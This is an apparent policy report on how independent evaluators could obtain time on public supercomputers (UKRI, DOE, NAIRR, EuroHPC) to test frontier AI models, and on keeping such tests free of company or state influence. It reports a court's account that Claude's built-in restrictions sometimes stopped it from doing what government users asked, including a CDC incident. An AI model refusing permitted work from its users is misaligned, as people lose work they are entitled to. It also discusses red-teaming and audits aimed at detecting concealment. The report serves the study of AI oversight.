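UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, handles most applications for the AI Research Resource. Its simplest route, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or on Zenith, a Cambridge machine that replaced Dawn in the scheme in October 2026. The maximum is more than three times what the basic agent campaign described earlier would need.

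Universities, companies and charities can apply to Gateway at any time. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff give applications a "light touch" review, award time every fortnight and expect successful applicants to have access about a month after applying. In November 2025 UKRI was still allowing up to two months for this.

Gateway's suggested topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and can explain their decisions, so red-teaming a commercial model could qualify. But applicants must show that their use of AI is new and that the project supports government priorities, such as the industrial strategy. An evaluator who only wanted to rerun an existing test on a new model would have a weak case.

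A good application can still fail. When there is not enough machine time for everyone, UKRI chooses partly at random among applications of similar quality and gives priority to people who have not used the machines before. An evaluator who applied again for each new model would lose that priority after the first award. The three months also begin as soon as UKRI makes the award, so an evaluator cannot save the hours for a model released later in the year.

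Businesses and some other non-academic organisations, but not universities, have to pay part of the project's cost because free computing counts as a subsidy. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the computing can make up at most 70% of that cost. If the computing were worth £20,000, the organisation would need to spend at least £8,600 on other things, such as salaries.

Larger projects need the *AI open access call*, which offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, from a total of 8 million. Applications closed on 17 July 2026, and projects could start from 24 August. The priorities were fusion energy, materials science, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The last of these includes new algorithms and software tools, so some interpretability research could fit, but a safety test of a commercial chatbot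 would be a poor fit.

Applicants also review up to five of one another's proposals each. The *AIRR compute opportunity* explains that UKRI separates the groups of reviewers so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. But companies can apply too, so an evaluator's plan for testing one developer's model could be sent to that developer's competitor. The evaluator would have to leave confidential details out of the proposal.

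An earlier call suited safety research better. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) covered fundamental AI research and AI for defence and national security, and an independent panel of AI researchers promised to judge applications rapidly. But it was open only from 30 June to 7 July 2025. Only universities and public research organisations could apply, so a non-profit evaluator could not have applied alone.

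The UK's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British start-ups, gives some of them up to 1 million GPU-hours each, a hundred times the Gateway limit, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The first recipients included Cosine, which makes an AI coding assistant, and Doubleword, which helps people run AI tasks more cheaply. A start-up that tests models might qualify, but the fund's purpose is to help British AI companies grow.

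AISI's priority access puts it in a much better position than any of these applicants. It can also share its time, as it did with Geodesic Research, so an outside group with a good safety project may do better to ask AISI than to wait for a suitable call.

### The US Department of Energy's programmes

The DOE awards most of the time on its open research machines through two annual competitions. The larger, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), allocates up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. For 2027 it accepted proposals from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and expected to announce the awards in November. Anyone from a university, company or government laboratory can apply, including researchers outside the US.

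INCITE looks for projects that could not run on a smaller machine. A typical award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, and each node-hour covers several accelerator chips. The basic agent campaign needs about 2,800 GPU-hours, far too little to be competitive. INCITE advises applicants who request less than a fifth of the average award to consider another programme unless they can make a strong case for using such a large machine.

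The smaller competition is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which distributes 10% to 30% of the time on the DOE's main open machines. Proposals for the year beginning in July 2026 were due on 26 January. The DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* limits the narrative to 15 pages and gives 29 May as the deadline for decisions.

ALCC projects must support the department's mission and already have funding. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*, applicants must also name a programme manager or sponsor, and those without a sponsor's input "will not be competitive". The NNSA is listed as a possible sponsor and might support more work like its tests of Claude. A university group interested in whether models deceive their users would have a harder time finding a sponsor.

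The directors of the computing centres control the remaining time. They usually give small awards to people preparing for a larger competition, but according to the ALCC guidance they can also use the time to advance their centre's strategic goals. Applications are open all year. Applying to a director is probably the best DOE route for an outside evaluator, since one centre can approve the project without waiting for a national competition. But the evaluator would depend heavily on the director's interest in the project.

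Some centres have little time left to allocate by the middle of the year. NERSC, the DOE's computing centre at Berkeley, accepts proposals all year but awards most of its time before the year begins. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, also has a claim on the department's machines.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation, is the US programme that best fits safety testing. It gives researchers access to computers and other resources from federal agencies, companies and non-profits. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a focus area. US universities, non-profits and government bodies can apply, as can small businesses with federal grants.

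Safety was even more prominent when NAIRR began. The first call, in 2024, listed testing and evaluating AI systems first among its research aims, followed by accuracy, interpretability and resistance to attacks, according to the NAIRR Pilot instructions. Later calls have covered many more subjects, including agriculture and manufacturing.

A full request needs a three-page proposal and takes roughly one to two months. Smaller projects can make a "start-up" request, which needs only a short description and gets a decision within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). That is fast enough for some pre-deployment tests, but machine time is capped, and the evaluator would still need a machine in the pool that was large and secure enough for the model.

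NAIRR is becoming more permanent. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for it (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). That centre would be well placed to create a faster route for safety tests.

### Free use, paid use and forbidden subjects

DOE centres don't charge for open research, but they expect the researchers to publish their results. Researchers who want to keep their results proprietary pay the full cost of the machine time under a separate agreement.

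Under INCITE's rules, using proprietary software or data does not by itself make a project proprietary, so an evaluator could run a developer's secret weights using free computing time as long as the results were public. But if a contract let the developer remove findings, as the agreements for evaluators inside AI companies do, a centre might decide that the project was proprietary and charge for it. Paying would not make the process faster, because proprietary projects go through the same review.

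ALCC does not accept projects that need a proprietary agreement, but it lets companies keep some of their work private if they release "a meaningful list of research results and data". An evaluator might meet that condition by publishing scores and methods while withholding the models' most dangerous answers.

Centres also require progress reports. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) requires a quarterly report from each INCITE and ALCC project, and a final report from the others. Because these reports go to the centre, an evaluator would need to agree with the developer in advance on what they could contain.

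Oak Ridge's rules on content are a more serious obstacle. OLCF prohibits national security information on its systems, including information about the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The head of a project is responsible for knowing whether it generates such information. A red-teamer who asks a model for help with a nerve agent cannot know what the model will write, and a successful attack on the model might produce information that the rules forbid.

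Hacking tests could break another rule, which bars users from intentionally introducing or using malicious software. An evaluator would need written permission to run a practice attack, even on an isolated network. Oak Ridge's open machines are therefore better for testing whether a model is honest or reliable than for testing whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Users at Oak Ridge also have no right to privacy. The company that runs the laboratory can read any file or message on the system and pass it to authorised people or investigators without telling the user.

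### Who may log in

Nationality rules differ between machines. Oak Ridge refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and nobody may use its computers on behalf of people from those countries. Most other foreign researchers can apply. Berkeley Lab's *Confidential, Sensitive and Proprietary Info* says that NERSC's systems include some technology that foreign nationals cannot access without an export licence.

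Background checks can take longer than a test. In 2012 ORNL's *Become a User* gave processing times of 3 to 5 days for US citizens, 15 days for most foreigners and 35 to 40 days for citizens of countries it considered sensitive. Those figures are old, but an evaluator with an international team should complete the checks before it receives a model.

The developer may also worry about the machine's other users. Oak Ridge runs sensitive and ordinary projects on the same machines, and OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn that foreign nationals may be on the system while a sensitive program runs. The centre separates the files and nodes of the two kinds of project, but that might not satisfy a developer under an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which applied to foreigners inside the US.

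Eligibility for the UK and EU programmes depends more on where applicants work. Applicants to the AI Research Resource must be affiliated with a UK organisation, and their projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. In the EU, organisations from member states and associated countries can apply. American evaluators such as METR would generally need a European partner, although EuroHPC's governing board can make exceptions that serve the EU's interests.

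### EuroHPC's slow and fast routes

EuroHPC allocates up to half the time on its largest machines and up to 35% on mid-sized ones. The host countries allocate the rest. An evaluator who wants to use JUPITER could therefore apply to EuroHPC or through Germany.

EuroHPC's Regular Access gives large projects a year of machine time. It had two deadlines in 2026, on 30 March and 4 September, and projects may wait up to four months after a deadline to start, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*. A separate route for AI research had six deadlines and gives access within a month. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) opens that route to scientists and public bodies and includes research on ethical AI and large language models, so it best suits a university or the EU's AI Office.

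Evaluators can run small tests through Benchmark Access, which is for measuring how software performs on a particular machine. According to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, it has monthly deadlines and applicants get a decision within three weeks. An evaluator could use it to check that a large model runs properly, then apply elsewhere for time to test the model's behaviour.

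The fastest routes are for businesses, through EuroHPC's AI Factories, which combine AI-ready supercomputers with technical support. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers small amounts of computing time within two working days, with no competition. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, with approval in four working days. Both are free for small companies and start-ups.

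A European start-up that evaluates AI could probably use the Fast Lane for a real pre-deployment test, but a university or public testing body could not, even though it might have fewer conflicts of interest. EuroHPC has shown that a public programme can approve 50,000 GPU-hours in less than a week, so researchers wait longer for decisions largely because of policy.

The publication rules also favour small companies. The EuroHPC regulation on EUR-Lex requires most users to take an open-science approach to what they learn, but exempts small companies doing private innovation. Other businesses can buy time for commercial use at market prices, but commercial use may take up no more than 20% of EuroHPC's share of a machine. The governing board sets the detailed open-science rules, so it could let academic evaluators withhold model answers that would help someone build a weapon.

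### Annual calls and sudden releases

Developers seldom announce release dates far ahead, so an evaluator may learn of a new model at any point between two deadlines. The average delay is then:

average wait = half the time between deadlines + time from deadline to access

INCITE has one application deadline a year, and access begins about six and a half months later, at the start of the new year. The average wait after receiving a model is therefore 12 and a half months. Someone who received a model on 16 June 2026, the day after the deadline, could not expect INCITE time until January 2028 if the programme kept the same schedule.

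The table uses this formula for programmes with regular deadlines, and the programme's own estimate for the others. "Not stated" means the call contains no publication rule.

| Route | Largest usual award | Wait for access | Does testing a commercial model fit? | What must be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | Probably, if the method is new | Not stated |
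| UK open access | 1.4 million GPU-hours | At least 5 weeks after a deadline | Only as part of AI-for-science work | Not stated |
| INCITE | 2 million node-hours | 12.5 months on average | Yes, but most tests are too small | Results, unless the user pays |
| ALCC | Varies by machine | 11 months on average | With a DOE sponsor | At least some results |
| DOE director's time | Small | No fixed schedule | If the centre agrees | Results, unless the user pays |
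| NAIRR start-up | Capped | Up to 2 weeks for a decision | Yes | Not stated |
| NAIRR full request | No fixed limit | 1 to 2 months for a decision | Yes | Not stated |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Varies by machine | Up to 2 months on average | Probably | Open-science rules apply |
| EuroHPC Regular Access | Varies by machine | Up to 7 months on average | Probably | Open-science rules apply |
| AI Factory Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days for approval | Perhaps, for a small company | A report, but private results allowed |

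AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Of the routes in the table, only the Fast Lane could have given them time on a machine within that period, leaving about one working day for testing. If testers had 30 days, the maximum under the US executive order, a NAIRR start-up award would leave them a little over two weeks. Getting machine time through Gateway would probably take the whole 30 days.

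Evaluators could apply for time before they have a model to test, but many programmes discourage users from saving hours for later. ALCC takes back part of any unused time on 1 November and 1 March and gives it to other projects, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. A group that saved its whole award for a model due in the spring could lose much of it before the model arrived.

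A better approach is to win a year-long award for continuous research and switch to testing a new model when one becomes available. The group could spend most of the year studying open-weight models, which would use its hours steadily and keep its software working. It would need to describe the switch in its proposal, because INCITE checks for changes of scope when it renews a project. The developer would also have to accept the machine's security.

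### Research that can wait

Annual calls work much better for interpretability research on open-weight models. Researchers can download the model before they apply, have no release date to meet, and can publish everything. Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of the trillion-parameter model used earlier would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, just above the minimum for the UK's open-access call.

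The delay is still a drawback, because a model that was new when a team applied to INCITE in June 2026 would be at least six months old when the work began and 18 months old when a one-year award ended. But a method for finding hidden behaviour can remain useful after the model is out of date. Reviewers are also more likely to support a new method than a safety report on one product, since they judge scientific originality among other criteria.

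### Reserving capacity for safety tests

Supercomputer centres already make exceptions for work that loses value if delayed, such as epidemic and storm forecasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, centres put research on the virus ahead of other projects. ALCC's official purposes include responding to national emergencies, and the EuroHPC regulation lets the EU request direct access for health and climate emergencies, or for cases it considers essential to its security.

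The European Commission could perhaps use the security provision to test a dangerous model during an investigation under the AI Act. The regulation doesn't mention AI testing, so the Commission would have to argue that the case was essential. In the UK, the open-access terms let officials pause other projects for "urgent national requirements", which could also cover an emergency test by AISI.

An urgent-computing queue stops or delays other jobs when an important one arrives. Suppose a test needs 160 of Isambard-AI's chips for 17 hours. If the interrupted jobs save their progress every hour, they lose on average half an hour of work per chip, or 80 GPU-hours in total. If they are day-long jobs that save nothing, they lose about 12 hours per chip, or 1,920 GPU-hours. The operator could avoid this loss by waiting for running jobs to finish, but the wait might use up a day of a very short testing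 period.

Urgent queues work best when emergencies are rare. Several developers release new models throughout the year, so other users would face frequent interruptions if every release counted as urgent. It would be fairer to use the queue only when there is a specific reason for alarm, such as a model doing unexpectedly well on a weapons test.

An operator could make a standing reservation for routine tests. Reserving 16 of Isambard-AI's chips all year would take about 140,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.3% of the machine's capacity and as much as 14 full Gateway awards. Other users could lose less time than that if the operator ran short jobs on the chips whenever evaluators did not need them.

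In autumn 2026, EuroHPC's governing board backed the selection of Destination Earth to receive machine time for 2027 and 2028, according to a list of decisions from EuroHPC JU. Destination Earth is an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather. The board could treat AI testing similarly if the EU considered it strategically important.

Oak Ridge already offers a smaller version of this. People with an existing project can ask for a set of nodes at a particular time, a longer job or a higher place in the queue, and a council reviews these requests every week. An evaluator with a year-long director's award could ask for nodes when a model was about to arrive. A weekly review is too slow for a five-day test but could work if the evaluator had 30 days.

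A dedicated partition takes the most machine time from other users. Full fine-tuning of the hypothetical model would need about 168 chips, which provide 1.47 million GPU-hours a year. That is slightly more than the largest award in the UK's open-access call and about 18% of the call's total budget. If evaluators used the partition for four months a year, it would sit idle for the other eight unless the operator could safely lend it out. Lending is difficult because the operator would have to clear and recheck the machines after each outside user to protect the secret weights.

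| Arrangement on Isambard-AI | GPU-hours a year | What other users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent queue, 12 tests of 160 chips for 17 hours | About 34,000 if interrupted jobs save hourly | Some work in progress, and certainty about when jobs will finish |
| Standing reservation of 16 chips | 140,000 | A small, predictable share, less if short jobs can fill the gaps |
| Dedicated partition of 168 chips | 1.47 million | About 3% of the machine, even when nobody is testing |

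A centre could reserve a few chips for evaluators and give them the right to borrow more for a few days. They could use 16 chips for question sets and manual red-teaming, and the centre could clear another 152 when they needed to retrain a model. The centre would have to secure those extra nodes before copying any weights to them.

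## Keeping the findings independent of companies and of the state

A public supercomputer can let an evaluator test a model without using the developer's servers, but the people who own and run the machine may still prefer a particular result. National laboratories work with the companies whose models they might test, and governments sometimes favour or punish particular developers. There is no published case of a company or an official changing the result of a model test on a public supercomputer, but this is weak reassurance because no such test of a proprietary frontier model has been published.

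### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve those it should be checking. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits the economist George Stigler with formalising the theory. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) defines capture more broadly to include regulators that serve other special interests instead of the public.

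*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An official may depend on a company for information, hope to work there one day, or run a joint project with it. Officials who spend most of their time with an industry's experts can also come to share those experts' outlook without any pressure, which scholars call cultural capture.

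According to *Law Proofing the Future*, regulatory capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, the industry knows much more than its regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. A public supercomputer would give evaluators their own computing power, and a copy of a model's weights would reduce the developer's knowledge advantage. But evaluators would still struggle to keep up with new releases.

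Research on capture in AI has concentrated on laws and policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) warns that the industry's influence in the US could lead to regulation that puts private interests ahead of public ones. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) examined news articles about large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence of how companies try to shape laws and public debate, but they are a poor guide to whether a laboratory has softened a test report, because that would probably happen in private.

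Pressure can also come from people who want AI to fail. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists groups whose income AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies and higher education. Universities run some public supercomputers, so an operator could be biased against a model as well as for it.

### Where companies could influence a laboratory

Staff at three nuclear weapons laboratories use OpenAI's o3 on Venado. OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to more joint work on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, so Los Alamos could end up both using and testing the company's models. If it reported that a later model was dangerous, OpenAI might be less willing to install the next one, and the laboratory's scientists could lose a tool they want. However, people who use a model for weapons research have good reasons to learn its faults, so they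 may be more tempted to keep a bad result private than to avoid finding one.

Chip makers have less influence over testing, because a laboratory that already has its machine does not need their approval to run a test. Los Alamos is designing its next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and the head of the NNSA said that the Genesis Mission "calls for exactly these kinds of partnerships". Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers, so it could lose sales if a test result led a government to restrict those developers' models. A chip maker has more influence when a laboratory is negotiating for its next machine, or when the company helps to pay for one, as AMD did with Lux.

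The Genesis Mission, the US programme to speed up science with AI, brings together many such relationships. In May 2026 the DOE set up a consortium to expand the programme's work with industry. By July the consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Microsoft, whose models CAISI tests, pledged $60 million. Two-thirds of this is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years, and the rest is engineering and other support.

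Microsoft's contribution is about 1% of the more than $5 billion the federal government has committed to the programme, so the DOE could manage without it. The contribution may matter more to individual researchers. A scientist whose project relies on free Microsoft credits might hesitate to publish a damaging test of a Microsoft model.

People who move between a laboratory and a developer may also be reluctant to criticise a former or future employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the person leading an audit own no shares directly in the company, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, people who recently left the company could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor from elsewhere. But a subcontractor could then do the real work while the lead auditor only lends their name to it. Requiring lead auditors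 to sign their findings would make this riskier for them.

A developer can also influence evaluators by controlling access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can monitor evaluators who use its interface and can cut them off. Keeping a copy of a model on a public supercomputer prevents this for that model, provided the contract does not let the developer recall it early. But evaluators will also want access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may believe their future access depends on favourable findings, even when their pay does not.

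CAISI faces a similar difficulty because it both tests models and serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its agreements with developers also support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Close cooperation helps developers fix weaknesses quickly, but the centre needs to stay on good terms with the companies it judges.

These opportunities for influence are not evidence that a company has changed a laboratory's findings. But developers have limited what the public learns from evaluators who work inside their companies. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's October 2026 assessment.

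### The state's own interests

Governments want their own AI industries to succeed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists strengthening US leadership in science, medicine and technology among the programme's goals. The UK gives some British AI start-ups free time on Isambard-AI, and the EU offers similar help to European start-ups. A laboratory that takes part in such a programme may be tempted to play down dangers in its own country's models and exaggerate those in foreign ones.

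Outsiders can check whether findings about a foreign model are biased if the model is open-weight. If an American laboratory published a harsh report on such a model from China, anyone with enough chips could download the model and repeat the tests. A classified test of a proprietary American model is much harder to check, because outsiders have neither the model nor the questions.

The tests under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on reviewing models before release, are classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with the government's assessments of medicines and vehicles, which combine published criteria, public consultation and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. If officials decided that an AI model did not need a review, the public could not tell whether the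 model was weak at hacking or the test was poor.

Some secrecy is necessary because a good test question about nuclear weapons can reveal something about their design. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep its detailed tests secret but publish the threshold that triggers a review. Export controls on computer hardware already work this way, using public measures such as processor speed. Developers would know the threshold, though some might try to keep a model's score just below it.

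### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2026 the US government took action against Anthropic, a developer whose models it was also testing. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses of the models.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but would not allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept on 24 February. If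 it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

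On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the statute on supply-chain risks. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude once it was running on a national security system. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

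The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court did not believe that officials feared sabotage, partly because they had kept negotiating a contract with the company and were discussing using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about the other statute. The court found ample support for the view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. The department was therefore unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority held that the department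 had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

The government's concern is reasonable, even if its motives were not, because an army that depends on a model needs to know that the model will not refuse an order during an operation. But the evidence on refusals is weaker than it first appears. The only incident in the California court's account of the facts involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

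Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won, it might not regain the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, MeriTalk reported, and even the California ruling does not require it to keep using Claude. Anthropic itself had argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

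Neither ruling depended on a model test, so the case is not evidence that the government has altered one. However, if the California court is right, officials chose a punishment and wrote the security assessment afterwards. In those circumstances, few people would have trusted a government laboratory's report on Claude, because a bad result would have helped the government in court and a good one would have embarrassed it.

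The dispute also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they let a government laboratory test. The Pentagon counted Claude's refusals as a sign of unreliability, even though an evaluator might see them as a sign of safety. A company in Anthropic's position could fear that cooperating with the laboratory would give the Pentagon evidence to use against it.

### Separating the standard from the test

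In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency would both help set the standard for "covered frontier models" and decide whether a model meets it. If the standard were badly designed, no outside body with the right expertise would be able to notice.

The order spreads the work a little. IAPS, a think tank, notes that the NSA must consult other officials on both the threshold and decisions about individual models, but these officials all belong to the executive branch. The NSA must consult NIST, which includes CAISI, on the threshold but not on individual models.

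The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines a service before an agency authorises it.

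Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are suited to independent assessment because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they therefore do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in the decision. It accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

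The proposal would make the assessor independent of the developer, but much less independent of the state. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors the proposed centres, so an assessor that criticised the NSA's standard would be criticising part of its own funder. The department was also in court against Anthropic when the proposal appeared. The current system has no second group of experts who could find technical mistakes, and the proposal would still add one.

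An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. It could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. However, its tasks would include developing methods that help US companies remain "the trusted source for global AI solutions", so it would still have a duty to promote US industry.

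### Would the FFRDC rules protect DOE laboratories?

Most DOE laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, so the federation's argument could apply to them too. Federal rules require these centres to operate objectively and independently in the public interest, and to avoid organisational conflicts of interest. A private consultancy might be tempted to sell favourable test reports, but a laboratory could not lawfully do so.

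But the limits on outside work mainly control whom a laboratory may work for and who pays. They do not stop it from using a company's product or doing research with the company. Los Alamos was an FFRDC when it installed o3, and the Genesis consortium includes laboratories as well as 157 companies. The department encourages these relationships, so its approval is a poor safeguard against them.

The rules could even hinder independent testing. A DOE laboratory usually needs the department's approval before it works for anyone else, so a university or charity could not simply hire one to examine a model. Laboratories that are FFRDCs must also disclose their affairs fully to their sponsors, which makes it difficult to keep an evaluator's work private from the DOE.

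One solution is for the laboratory to run only the machine, while an evaluator from another organisation chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Assessors from a defence FFRDC could do this, but a university or non-profit group would be more independent of the government. The laboratory could still interfere by reading files or withdrawing machine time, but it would not have to judge a model that its own scientists use.

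### What public hosting still offers

An evaluator using a public machine does not need the developer's money for computing, which is a real but small advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that its most basic kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The basic agent campaign described earlier, at about 2,800 GPU-hours, would cost about $8,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, or less than 3% of even the low estimate for an audit. Most of the rest probably pays for skilled people's time, so an evaluator with free computing still needs someone other than the developer to pay its staff.

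Computing is a larger share of the cost of interpretability research. Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, or $165,000 at the same price. A small independent group might therefore be able to do such work only if it gets free machine time.

Public bodies also have legal duties that private companies do not. In the US, Congress can question a department's officials, its inspector general can investigate, and journalists can request records under freedom of information law. These duties make it harder to hide interference permanently, but enforcing them is slow and there are gaps. For example, freedom of information law exempts classified information and trade secrets, which together could cover most of a report on an unreleased model.

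The strongest argument for public hosting is that the developer does not control the logs. The military's use of Claude shows that this is possible. The version of Claude for national security customers records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the company cannot directly see how the military uses its model.

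Regulators in other industries run test environments, and *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions those for food, medical devices and vehicle emissions. Tan and colleagues go further, arguing that governments, national laboratories, universities and other publicly accountable institutions should host AI models for general use. Their argument is about open models, and one of the researchers works at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which could receive more funding if governments agreed. But the argument also applies to testing, since evaluators cannot rely on results from a model that its developer may have changed.

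### The AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* apply to audits of whole companies, not just single models. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could gain if its recommendations increase demand for audits.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Main rules on independence |
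|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Well-hidden abilities; any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods; income from several sources; disclosed contract terms |
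| AAL-3, high | Years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several auditors; payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body that sees full reports |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

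In January 2026 the paper forecast that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

A copy of a model on a public supercomputer could give evaluators the deep access to one model that AAL-3 requires, and enough time for the longer tests at AAL-2. But levels above AAL-1 also require access to the company's staff, records and other models, so the copy alone would not raise an audit to those levels.

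The levels are also less useful for judging an audit's independence from the state. They rise as auditors rule out more ways for the company to deceive them, but there is no matching scale for a government that hides or distorts a result. In the paper's description of AAL-4, the government takes part by providing legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information. An audit could therefore reach the highest level and still be open to political pressure, although the paper says auditors should be free from it.

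### Safeguards for a public machine

Before testing starts, the evaluator, the developer and the host should agree that the evaluator will publish its conclusions whatever they are. The evaluator should also record its questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. If the questions are secret, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change but not the contents.

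The developer and any government agency that sees the draft should each have a fixed period in which to correct factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording the company's objections and explaining in the report what the auditors did not examine and why. These rules help even at AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements and readers need to know which ones. They do not help the auditor detect anything the company has concealed.

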